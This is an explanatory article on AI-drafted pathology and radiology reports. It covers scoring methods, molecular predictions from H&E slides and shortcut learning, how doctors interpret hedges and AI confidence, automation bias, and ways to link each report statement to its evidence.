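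Text in an AI-generated pathology report can come from another patient's report. *Automated Histopathology Report Generation via Pyramidal Feature Extraction* (Halici, Cebeci and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each draft with a library of reference reports and replaces the draft with a library report if the two match closely. This may improve the wording, but comparing texts can't confirm that the substituted details appear on the current slide.

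Singh, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *PathReportEval*, propose scoring reports by clinical field rather than by shared words. Suppose a reference report has four fields: diagnosis, grade, necrosis and invasion of vessels. A draft gets the diagnosis right and the grade wrong, omits the other two fields and adds calcifications. Three of the method's four measures would be:

- Coverage: 1 of the 4 reference fields is correct, or 25%.
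- Hallucination: 2 of the draft's 3 fields lack support in the reference, or 67%.
- Contradiction: 1 of the 2 shared fields disagrees, or 50%.

The fourth measure repeats the coverage calculation for the most important fields, which tend to be features visible on the slide. The method catches the wrong grade, but it would count the calcifications as a hallucination even if they were on the slide and the original pathologist had left them out.

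### Assistants that choose where to look

*Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues, 2025) points out that pooling a slide into one summary can lose detail. Its alternative, GIANT, gives a general-purpose model an overview of the slide and lets it request crops at different magnifications until it answers. SlideSeek uses several AI agents built around PathChat+, a pathology assistant that answers questions about images. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026) describes SlideSeek's workflow as fixed, with a supervisor agent directing explorer agents and a report following. These systems can record each region they examine, so a developer could attach the relevant crop to each sentence of the microscopic description.

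PathChat+ has done well in a comparison with pathologists. *DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans et al., 2026) tested PathChat+, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 300 cases with 1,236 images, and had 31 pathologists read subsets of the same cases. PathChat+ did not differ significantly from subspecialty experts on four of six tasks, compared with two for Gemini and one for GPT-5. The comparison with experts covered at most 115 cases, so it could have missed moderate differences. Developers of PathChat co-wrote the study. A pathologist chose the close-up regions, so the models didn't have to find them.

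One task was to classify tumors as benign, uncertain, in situ or malignant. The models made these errors on the full set:

| Model | Benign tumors called malignant | Malignant tumors called benign |
|---|---|---|
| PathChat+ | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 | 10.7% | 33.5% |

PathChat+ never answered "uncertain" or "in situ". This lowered its accuracy only slightly, because only about ten cases belonged in those categories. But when pathologists misclassified a benign or malignant tumor, they more often chose one of these middle categories, which would alert the treating doctor to some doubt, while PathChat+'s wrong answers gave no such warning.

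### Scoring description and diagnosis separately

Liao and colleagues built EviPathBench to separate reading the image from drawing a conclusion. Ten pathologists marked regions on 1,822 slides at each of the three magnifications. They described every region and wrote a diagnostic summary for each sequence of regions. The researchers turned this material into multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%:

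| What the model receives | What it chooses | Best model | Pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image region | The matching description | 63.5% | 93.6% |
| A description | The matching image region | 67.7% | 92.3% |
| The organ and three written descriptions | The diagnosis or a related detail | 93.4% | 96.6% |

The best models trailed pathologists by 25 to 30 points when they had to match images with words, but by only 3 points when they received the descriptions in writing. So a fluent diagnosis in a draft is weak evidence that the description above it is right.

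However, the 93.4% probably overstates the models' diagnostic reasoning. The same pathologist wrote the descriptions and the correct summary, while the wrong options were chosen to differ in wording, so a model could raise its score by matching phrases. Two models with only seven or eight billion parameters tied for the top score, which fits this explanation. The researchers chose the wrong options for the image questions similarly, so those questions were not unusually hard. General-purpose models newer than the GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash tested here may score higher.

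Finding the right region was even harder. The models received a slide and a description and had to mark the matching area. The score was the overlap between the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. No model averaged above 0.09 at any magnification, while choosing the center of the permitted search area scored 0.25 at 10× and 0.28 at 40×. A marked region in a draft may therefore not contain the feature the sentence describes.

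In another test, models searched breast cancer slides without a description to guide them. Gemini-3-Flash kept 52% of the tumor tiles at 2.5×, 18% at 10× and 2% at 40×. Most of the decline came from the limit on tiles, since the rules allowed only 36 per slide at 40×. On a subset of 45 slides, a program given the tumor's exact location kept just 3.0% at that magnification, against Gemini's 2.2%. A pathologist also doesn't need to inspect every patch of tumor to make a diagnosis.

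### Predicting DNA changes from an H&E slide

Some models predict features that no pathologist can see on an H&E slide. A well-studied example is microsatellite instability (MSI), in which unrepaired copying errors build up in short, repeated stretches of DNA. In colorectal cancer, doctors use MSI status to help decide on immunotherapy and identify Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk.

To build a predictor, developers collect slides from tumors that a laboratory has already tested. They label each whole slide with the test result, so nobody has to mark regions on it. They then pool the slide's tiles into a summary and train a classifier to turn the summary into a score. The classifier can pick up visible features that often accompany MSI, such as large numbers of lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) and pools of mucus.

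*Deepath-MSI* is among the most accurate of these models. Its developers used 5,070 slides from seven groups of patients and reported an AUROC of 0.98, meaning it gave a tumor with MSI a higher score than one without it 98% of the time. In a real-world group, it detected 95% of MSI cases and correctly ruled out MSI in 91% of the others. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Microsatellite Instability From Haematoxylin and Eosin-Stained Histopathology* (Kanani, Salot and Nagda, 2026), a review, reports a median AUROC of 0.895 across the 51 studies with usable figures.

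Results can be much worse outside the hospitals where developers built a model. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer* pooled tests on outside data and found 80% sensitivity and 54% specificity. That analysis counted images rather than patients, so the comparison below is only illustrative. It applies both sets of figures to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have MSI:

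| | Deepath-MSI, real-world group | Pooled outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| MSI cases flagged | 190 | 160 |
| MSI cases missed | 10 | 40 |
| Other patients flagged | 72 | 368 |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 30% |

Even with the better model, about one in four flags would be wrong. Its developers propose using it for pre-screening to reduce the number of molecular tests. This is sensible if the laboratory tests everyone the model flags and accepts that it will miss about 5% of MSI cases.

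### Shortcuts behind molecular predictions

A model can correctly predict microsatellite instability (MSI) or a mutation for a reason that won't hold in the next patient. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. In colorectal cancer, MSI often occurs together with a BRAF mutation, so a model trained to predict either one may learn the appearance of tumors that have both. When tumors with and without the BRAF mutation were analyzed separately, MSI predictions were substantially less accurate. BRAF predictions showed a similar pattern.

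The mix-up matters because the two findings point to different drugs: immunotherapy for MSI, and drugs that block BRAF for the common V600E mutation.

Tumor grade can also serve as a shortcut. In Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), Dawood and colleagues give results for predicting TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer. One model's AUROC was 0.83 across all tumors in the collection used for training and 0.77 among high-grade tumors. On an outside collection, the figures were 0.61 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This model used slide features from TITAN, which its developers had pretrained on 330,000 slides, so large-scale pretraining didn't remove the problem.

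A drop in accuracy within one grade doesn't prove that a model is using a misleading shortcut, because a mutation may itself make cells look more abnormal. But the doctor who receives the prediction already has the grade and needs to know what the prediction adds. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that the models scored just over 80% on some tasks, compared with about 75% using grade alone.

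Slide scanners cause another kind of confounding. If one hospital contributes most of the aggressive cancers and uses its own type of scanner, a model can learn to associate that scanner's colors with aggressive cancer. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for a prostate biopsy system, warns that validation data with the same pattern will make the model look better than it is. Testing at new hospitals can expose a scanner shortcut, but it may not expose a model's reliance on the link between MSI and BRAF, which is biological and can occur at every hospital.

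### Why these are inferences, and which test to name

Under the sorting procedure, a molecular prediction is an inference, even if the slide is the model's only input and its AUROC is 0.98. A pathologist can't confirm MSI by looking at the slide, and a laboratory test can overturn the prediction while the slide stays the same. If a second model agrees after reading the same slide, that doesn't confirm the prediction either, since both models may be responding to the same lymphocytes.

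The report should name the test that would settle the question. *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* gives the standard tests for MSI, and *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* covers those for BRAF and HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target:

| Prediction | Confirmatory test |
|---|---|
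| MSI | PCR, which copies the repeated DNA so the laboratory can measure it, or immunohistochemistry (antibody staining) for the repair proteins MLH1, MSH2, MSH6 and PMS2 |
| BRAF mutation | DNA sequencing or PCR; for V600E, also immunohistochemistry with the VE1 antibody |
| HER2 status | Immunohistochemistry, followed if needed by FISH, which uses fluorescent probes to count copies of the gene |

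A recommendation to test for MSI should name the test, because "molecular testing advised" would be too vague. PCR and immunohistochemistry sometimes disagree for biological reasons, so the reader needs to know which one the laboratory used. When the result arrives, a context statement that gives the result and names the test should replace the prediction.

### A colon biopsy, line by line

Suppose an assistant receives one H&E slide and a request form, and the laboratory also runs models for MSI and BRAF. The invented draft has seven lines:

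| Draft | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Biopsy of the ascending colon." | Context statement | Compare the request form with the specimen label. |
| 2. "Irregular glands with large, dark nuclei invade the surrounding tissue." | Observation | Look at the glands at 10× and the nuclei at 40×. |
| 3. "Many lymphocytes among the tumor cells." | Observation | Count them at 40×. |
| 4. "Glands form about 70% of the tumor: grade 2." | Observation | Estimate the percentage again, then apply the rule that 50% to 95% means grade 2. |
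| 5. "Adenocarcinoma." | Inference from line 2 | Have a second pathologist review the slide; use immunohistochemistry if there is doubt. |
| 6. "MSI likely (model score 0.91)." | Inference from the slide | PCR, or immunohistochemistry for the four repair proteins. |
| 7. "BRAF V600E mutation likely." | Inference from the slide | DNA sequencing or PCR. |

The grade comes from applying a rule to features that are all visible on the slide, so another pathologist can confirm or correct it by looking at the same slide. The grade describes only the sampled tissue, and the whole tumor may receive a different grade when it is examined after surgery.

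"Adenocarcinoma" on a slide has much firmer support than "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, because pathologists can see the glands and invasion directly. It is still an inference, since other tests can prove it wrong. In the REG competition, for example, four systems mistook a stomach lymphoma for a poorly differentiated adenocarcinoma. Lee and colleagues note that less experienced pathologists make the same mistake on small biopsies, and immunohistochemistry can usually distinguish the two.

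Lines 3, 6 and 7 may not be independent evidence, because the MSI model may be relying on the lymphocytes and the BRAF model on the appearance of MSI. A doctor who added them together could count the same cells three times. The score of 0.91 means a 91% chance of MSI only if the laboratory has checked the model's calibration on its own patients. If PCR finds no MSI, the first five lines remain valid, the test result replaces line 6, and line 7 becomes less credible even before anyone sequences the BRAF gene.

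## How clinicians read hedges and AI confidence

The draft for the colon biopsy described MSI as "likely," with a score of 0.91. Even if the laboratory has checked the score's calibration, the word and the number help only if the doctor understands them as intended. For more than 20 years, researchers have studied how doctors interpret each other's hedges. Experiments on AI confidence are newer, and in several of them doctors followed wrong advice even when the software displayed its uncertainty.

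### What doctors understand by "probably"

In *Is terminology used effectively to convey diagnostic certainty in radiology reports?*, Khorasani and colleagues (2003) had radiologists and referring physicians rank 15 common phrases from most to least certain and found poor agreement. According to *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty*, the radiologists agreed most on "diagnostic of" and "unlikely".

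da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in radiology*, ran a similar survey at a cancer center in São Paulo. They asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring physicians to rank ten phrases from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favor). Agreement was again poor, with kappa values between 0.10 and 0.35. The table gives the mean rank of eight of the phrases, with the lowest and highest ranks in brackets:

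| Phrase | Radiologists | Referring physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.2 (1–10) | 9.2 (6–10) |
| Consistent | 9.0 (3–10) | 8.7 (4–10) |
| Suspicious | 8.2 (6–10) | 7.4 (5–9) |
| Probably | 7.8 (3–10) | 8.0 (6–9) |
| Possible | 6.9 (2–9) | 7.8 (5–9) |
| Indeterminate | 4.5 (1–10) | 4.9 (1–9) |
| Nonspecific | 4.5 (1–10) | 4.6 (1–10) |
| Unlikely | 2.7 (1–8) | 2.9 (1–9) |

The averages are close, but some individuals' rankings were far from them. A few of the extreme rankings may come from people who read the scale backward, since it's hard to see why a radiologist would rank "compatible" as the strongest evidence against a diagnosis. Radiologists ranked "suspicious" well above "possible", while referring physicians ranked "possible" slightly higher, so a radiologist who chose "suspicious" to sound more worried might not have conveyed the extra concern.

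Ranking is a strict test, though, because two doctors who swap "suggestive" and "suspicious" disagree about both ranks even if they would treat the patient the same way. Doctors look more consistent when they sort phrases into a few bands of probability. In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues asked 54 radiologists at a Philadelphia hospital to sort 26 terms into five bands, scored from 1 (below 10%) to 5 (above 90%). "Likely" averaged 3.67, a little under the 75% band, and "may represent" averaged 3.07, close to 50%. For most terms the standard deviation was about half a band. "Not excluded" had the widest spread and averaged 1.56.

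Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, used similar bands with 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability. This is the best evidence that doctors interpret such phrases similarly. But it compares groups, so a patient's radiologist and emergency physician could still interpret a phrase differently. If half the emergency physicians read a phrase as 25% and the other half as 75%, their average would match that of radiologists who all meant 50%.

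Radiologists also choose different phrases for the same level of certainty. *Radiologist Preferences, Agreement, and Variability in Phrases Used to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* (2019) asked 142 radiologists at one hospital for their preferred phrase at each of six levels. For complete confidence, "consistent with" was the most popular choice, but only 45% picked it. Agreement across the six levels, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.217.

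The phrases that doctors understand best are rare in practice. *Factors Impacting the Use of Terminology to Convey Diagnostic Certainty* searched the impressions of 5,598 abdominal imaging reports for 16 phrases and found at least one in 2,071 reports. Only 119 of those, about 6%, contained "diagnostic of", "represents" or "unlikely", the three phrases on which radiologists and referring doctors had agreed well. The rate for individual radiologists ranged from 0% to 14%. Habit may explain some of the rarity, but each of the three phrases also expresses a probability near the top or bottom of the scale, so a radiologist who thinks pneumonia is about 60% likely can't accurately use any of them.

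Some of the doubt in reports comes from the wording alone. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* compared CT reports with patients' final diagnoses. The more certain a report sounded, the more often the patient had appendicitis, so the hedges were informative. But when reviewers reassessed the wording against fixed thresholds of certainty, without looking at the scans again, the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. Nearly a quarter of the indeterminate reports were therefore indeterminate because of their wording.

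### Pathology phrases and the decision to treat

Pathologists also hedge often. Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014), in *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty in surgical pathology reports*, found expressions of uncertainty in the diagnostic line of 35% of 1,500 reports. They also asked 76 physicians at tumor boards (meetings where specialists discuss cancer cases) to rate, as a percentage, the certainty of diagnoses containing such phrases, and the answers varied widely. The wiki Libre Pathology lists the study's figures for attending clinicians on a scale of 0 to 100: 52 for "indefinite for", 55 for "cannot rule out", 57 for "suggestive of" and 76 for "consistent with". The first three figures are so close that a pathologist's careful choice among those phrases would have conveyed almost no difference in certainty.

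Doctors seem to agree on which phrases are stronger, but not on how strong each one is. In *Use of modifying phrases in surgical pathology reports* (Prieto, Vollmer and Shea, 2022), 160 physicians rated six phrases from 1 to 10. Individual ratings varied widely, but "highly consistent with" came out as the strongest and "some features of" as the weakest. Pathologists' ratings did not differ significantly from those of treating physicians.

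Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024), in *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, went a step further and asked whether doctors would start treatment. Seven pathologists and 29 other specialists at a cancer center in Jordan read nine invented diagnoses, each with a different hedge, and rated their certainty from 1 to 10:

| Phrase | Pathologists' mean | Clinicians' mean |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite for | 4.67 | 4.00 |
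| Cannot rule out | 5.17 | 4.46 |
| Cannot exclude | 5.17 | 5.46 |
| Suspicious for | 5.17 | 5.59 |
| Compatible with | 7.83 | 9.07 |
| Consistent with | 8.83 | 9.38 |

Clinicians' and pathologists' average certainty ratings for "suspicious for" differ by less than half a point. But almost half of the clinicians, and none of the pathologists, would have started treatment on a biopsy "suspicious for osteosarcoma", a bone cancer. With so few pathologists, this difference could be chance. It still shows how doctors can rate certainty similarly but make different decisions, because a decision also depends on how certain a doctor needs to be before acting.

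Individual ratings for "indefinite for" ranged from 4 to 5 among pathologists and from 1 to 8 among clinicians. Part of that difference comes from group size, since 29 clinicians will usually produce a wider range than seven pathologists. "Compatible with" was the only phrase with a significant difference in certainty between the groups, and readers were more certain than writers. In Grant and colleagues' radiology survey, writers were more certain than readers.

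Context can matter more than the wording of a hedge. "Cannot exclude" and "cannot rule out" mean the same thing, but most participants in the survey would have treated after reading "cannot exclude" about a fungal lung infection and not after reading "cannot rule out" about pancreatic cancer. Doctors may have judged that an unnecessary antifungal drug would do less harm than unnecessary cancer treatment.

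Phrases may also mean different things in different specialties. Lakhani and colleagues' radiologists put "not excluded" at anywhere from under 10% to 25%, while the clinicians in Lindley and colleagues' survey rated "cannot rule out" at 55 out of 100. The scales aren't equivalent, but the gap is large. If an assistant writes "pneumonia cannot be excluded" for the patient with a cough and a fever, one doctor may read it as a formality and another as an even chance.

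### Giving the reader a number

A percentage avoids the ambiguity of "likely", but the doctor still has to combine it with other evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, using 180 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. The radiologists estimated probabilities for many findings, with or without an AI model's probabilities and with or without the patient's history. Seeing the history improved their accuracy, but seeing the AI probabilities did not on average, even though the model alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

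Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates came largely from the same X-ray. A doctor double counts in the same way when they don't know the assistant has already taken the fever into account.

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, found a better result in another specialty. Twenty-one endoscopists watched 504 videos of growths in the colon and judged, with and without AI advice, whether each was an adenoma, a type that can become cancer. The advice shifted their answers more when it was right (an odds ratio of 3.48) than when it was wrong (1.85). An endoscopist who began at 50% would move to about 78% and 65%, respectively. The endoscopists weighed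 the AI's apparent reliability against their own case by case, and together they and the AI outperformed either alone. Part of the contrast may be because the endoscopists answered only one question about each growth, while the radiologists had to update many probabilities per X-ray.

Showing people that a model is unsure doesn't reliably stop them from agreeing with it. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells while seeing a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses (40%). That is high for experts who could see the score, but five people are too few to estimate the rate closely.

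Readers can also misread a numerical confidence score. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), adolescents labeled medical images with an AI's help, and the screen showed a "confidence" based on how far each prediction was from the decision threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a prediction of 51% would have a displayed confidence near 0%. A reader could easily think the AI was almost certainly wrong, when it had put the odds at about even. The researchers did not test how participants understood the score. Their conclusions about the AI's effect changed when they replaced the public labels with the consensus of independent radiologists, so a study of over-reliance also needs a sound reference standard.

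### Region marks and written explanations

Assistants can also show where they looked. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, tested this with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. The physicians read chest X-rays with advice that appeared to come from an AI, including its stated confidence. A "local" explanation marked the part of the image behind the advice. A "global" explanation compared the case with typical examples of the diagnosis. The physicians' diagnoses were correct this often:

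| Advice | Region marked on the image | Comparison with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the region helped physicians accept good advice but didn't help them reject bad advice. It also reduced the time they spent considering the advice, right or wrong. On these figures, physicians would still make more correct diagnoses overall with region marks if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. Buyers should treat the marks as a way to speed up agreement, and shouldn't assume that a box around a shadow makes a false "opacity" easier to catch.

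Neither the type of explanation nor the AI's stated confidence clearly changed how much the physicians said they trusted the AI. So a hospital can't learn from a satisfaction survey whether its doctors rely too much on an assistant.

Written explanations have had mixed effects. In the blood-cell study, researchers then explained why the model was uncertain. As a designer would want, the experts' confidence rose for correct predictions and fell for wrong ones that the model had marked as uncertain. For wrong predictions that the model had marked as certain, the effect was mixed. When experts became more confident in these cases, they said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. They seem to have taken this match as evidence that the model understood the case.

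*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gave expert radiologists either an assistant's labels alone or its full reasoning with a structured report. The radiologists approved of how the assistant worded uncertainty, for example by listing plausible alternatives in difficult cases. One rethought a conclusion after the assistant connected an enlarged heart with diffuse opacity and suggested heart failure. Another noticed that the windpipe was displaced to the right only after the assistant pointed it out. These anecdotes are useful, but the experts usually agreed with the assistant from the start, so the study provides little evidence about how radiologists respond when its reasoning is persuasive and wrong.

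None of these experiments tested color on its own. A red or amber highlight might draw attention to a doubtful sentence, but the experiments don't show whether doctors would interpret the colors more consistently than the word "suspicious".

### Saying nothing

An assistant could leave out statements it isn't sure of, and Agarwal and colleagues' results give some support for this. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's probability was close to 0% or 100% and less accurate when it was in the middle, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Hiding the middling estimates might have left a net benefit. Agarwal and colleagues themselves conclude that, unless radiologists' errors in combining evidence can be corrected, it would usually be better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to have the radiologist use the AI.

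If a draft report doesn't mention a finding, such as a rib fracture, the assistant may have found none, not looked for one, or been unsure. Referring doctors already have this problem with human reports. An assistant that withholds doubtful findings would need to tell the radiologist which kinds it withholds. Otherwise the radiologist couldn't distinguish a withheld 45% chance of pneumothorax from a normal result.

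### Experts and novices

Experience protects readers from wrong advice, but only partly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

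| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested an assistant only on cases the assistant gets right would conclude that its trainees read as well as its senior staff. The very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, but still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

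AI help also raises novices' confidence the most. In *OncoVision* (2025), another mammography study, junior radiologists' mean confidence rose from 0.75–0.79 to 0.88–0.91 with the software's help. Senior radiologists' confidence rose from 0.88 to 0.92 or 0.93, and experts' confidence, which averaged about 0.95, hardly changed. The juniors ended up at least as confident as the software, which averaged 0.87. Higher confidence is an improvement only where their accuracy rises to match. After wrong advice like that in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the same boost would make a trainee less likely to ask for a second opinion.

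The pattern isn't universal. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) had four novices and four more experienced readers report chest X-rays in free text, in a structured form, and in a structured form with AI assistance. All four experienced readers found the AI useful, compared with two of the novices. Only two novices rated their diagnostic confidence favorably, whichever format they used. All eight readers were satisfied with the AI-assisted form and only three with free text, but five felt confident in their diagnoses with the AI, compared with six with free text. With only eight readers, the study mainly shows that satisfaction with a tool and confidence in a diagnosis are separate outcomes.

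Most of these studies define expertise as skill in reading the image. The final reader of a report is often a doctor who can't read the image well enough to check the report, and who must take even the word "opacity" on trust. The internists and emergency physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study come closest to this group, but they saw the X-ray and the AI's advice, not a report that a radiologist had already signed.

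### Reading a report the assistant has drafted

When AI drafts a report, the radiologist edits instead of writing, and the results so far are mostly favorable. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a prospective study by Huang and colleagues in which a generative model drafted X-ray reports during routine care. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient with no loss of clinical accuracy. The model also flagged unexpected, clinically significant cases of pneumothorax.

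The largest set of published figures concerns Aidoc's First Read. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports the company's preliminary results from more than 20,000 cases. Independent subspecialist radiologists reviewed finished reports without knowing which ones had started as First Read drafts:

| | Without First Read | With First Read |
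|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| CT: reviewer agreed | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 4.4% | 2.4% |

The company describes these as relative reductions of 31% and 45%. In absolute terms, there were 1.5 fewer significant discrepancies per 100 chest X-rays and two fewer per 100 CT scans, which would be worthwhile gains at a hospital that reads hundreds of scans a day. The blinding is a strength, because a reviewer who knew about the AI might have looked harder for its mistakes or gone easier on them. But it doesn't make the two sets of reports comparable. If faster or more careful radiologists used First Read more often, or used it on simpler cases, that would explain some of the difference. The bigger improvement was on CT, whereas Aidoc (2026) describes the FDA's breakthrough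 designation as covering text for chest X-rays.

These averages are consistent with the automation-bias experiments. An assistant that is usually right can reduce the total number of errors even if radiologists accept most of its mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radiologists working alone make a significant error in 5 of 100 reports. An assistant makes an error in 4 of 100 drafts, and radiologists catch only one of the four. The final error rate falls from 5% to 3%, but three of the four draft errors remain in the final reports. An overall discrepancy rate can't show what share of the assistant's errors radiologists miss, and it counts a missed opacity and an unjustified "bacterial" together.

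Radiologists may correct errors in what an AI draft reports seeing more often than errors in what it infers. A radiologist who opens the X-ray can notice that a reported opacity isn't there. They can't check "bacterial, given the fever" against the image, and it may sound like something they would have written anyway. To find out which errors survive editing, researchers have to plant known errors in the drafts and count the corrections. Simulated drafts make that possible because the experimenter controls every sentence. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) used simulated drafts in a pilot study.

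### Would labels help?

No published reader study appears to have tested whether labeling observations and inferences separately changes what doctors conclude or do. Researchers have varied the AI's probability, its explanation and the format of the report, and measured accuracy, speed, trust or confidence. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025), for example, had seven radiologists read 50 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis with AI-drafted text, and measured agreement on each abnormality, confidence and mental demand. None of those outcomes shows whether a reader knew what a sentence was based on.

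*Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* has the closest comparison, between the assistant's labels alone and its full reasoning. The full reasoning connects visible features to a diagnosis, as in the heart failure example. But it also gives the radiologist more text, more findings and more hedges, so any benefit could come from one of those instead.

Labels seem likely to help with some problems. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study counted shared evidence twice, and a label saying that "pneumonia" is based on the opacity and the fever would give a doctor the information needed to avoid this. Doctors might not use it, though, since those radiologists could have worked out for themselves that the AI had read the same X-ray. A label such as "based on the referral" should also be less open to interpretation than a hedge such as "suspicious", which covers a wide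 range of probabilities.

There is less reason to expect labels to protect readers from a false observation. If an assistant marks a nonexistent opacity as "seen in the image", the label could make the claim easier to accept, as the region marks did in Prinster and colleagues' experiment. Judging by the mammography results, inexperienced readers would probably be at greater risk. Radiologists may also stop checking the labels if 95 out of 100 are right, and so miss the five that are wrong.

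An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give one group of doctors drafts with labels and another group the same drafts without them. Some drafts would contain an invented opacity and others an unsupported diagnosis, and the researchers would count how many of each the doctors corrected. They could then tell the doctors that the fever was a charting error and ask for a new probability of bacterial pneumonia. If labels work, the doctors who had them should lower their estimate more than the others, while still accepting that the opacity is there. The experiment should include referring doctors as well as radiologists, because referring doctors depend most on the wording.

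## Laying out the report and wording its uncertainty

Without that experiment, developers have to choose a layout and a vocabulary on indirect evidence.

### Sections, labels and links

A report can show what supports a statement by where the statement appears, by a label next to it, or by a link to the evidence:

| Layout | For the patient with a cough and a fever | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
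| Separate sections | "Opacity" under findings, "pneumonia" under impression, "fever" under history | Doctors already know the format | "New opacity" belongs in two sections, and a doctor who reads only the impression may miss the basis |
| A label on each sentence | "Seen in the image: opacity in the right lower lung" | The label works wherever the sentence appears | Long reports become cluttered, and a sentence with two claims needs two labels |
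| Links | Clicking "opacity" outlines it on the X-ray; clicking "fever" opens the referral | A reader can check the support directly | A wrong link can look convincing, and links disappear when someone prints the report |

The research on layout mostly compares structured reports with free text. *US perspective* (Vargas, 2015) cites a study of CT scans in cancer patients in which radiologists and referring doctors were both more satisfied with structured reports. Another study it cites is more informative because it didn't rely on satisfaction. Radiologists in that study used software that required them to state which heart arteries had significant narrowing, and they then agreed better on the number of narrowed arteries. Asking for a specific claim may therefore improve how radiologists read the images as well as how the report looks.

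A report can combine the three layouts. The finished report can keep its usual sections, while the software stores a label and a link for every claim and shows them to the radiologist during editing. The text itself should name any source outside the image in ordinary words, such as "given the fever in the referral", because those words remain when the report is printed or copied.

### Storing the evidence behind a sentence

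*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* describes how hospital software could store such links. Its authors work for Xylemed, a company in Dubai, and present a design without clinical results. The software would connect the image archive, the reporting system and the patient records. It would gather measurements and other evidence, help draft text from them, and pass the draft to a radiologist for review.

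The links belong to what the paper calls the evidence and provenance layer, where provenance means the origin of information. For each item, the layer records the source, the time, the software version where relevant, the review status and the connection to the final report. These details matter because a measurement that a radiologist has confirmed deserves more trust than an AI model's unchecked outline.

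The design uses two existing standards. DICOM covers medical images and the data attached to them, and FHIR covers the exchange of patient records between computer systems.

| Object | What it holds | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| DICOM Structured Reporting (template TID 1500) | Measurements | The width of the heart |
| DICOM Segmentation | The outline of a region | The outline of the opacity |
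| FHIR ImagingStudy | References to an exam and its images | Today's X-ray and last year's |
| FHIR Observation | A single finding or measurement | "Opacity, right lower lung" |
| FHIR DiagnosticReport | The finished report | The signed text |

The paper includes a sample record for its sentence about a stable 7 mm nodule. The record cites image 142 in series 3 of the current CT scan and image 138 in series 2 of a scan from November 2025. It also shows that a radiologist confirmed the measurement, that an AI model drew the outline and someone then reviewed it, and that the comparison used the earlier report and images. A radiologist who doubts the word "stable" can open both images and measure the nodule again.

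The sample record has no field for certainty or for the kind of statement. The name "FHIR Observation" doesn't indicate either, because the same type of object can hold an opacity from the X-ray or a body temperature from the chart. A developer would need to add both fields and a list of the items each inference relies on. For "pneumonia", the list would contain the opacity and the fever. If a nurse corrected the temperature, the software could find every inference that relied on it and alert the radiologist.

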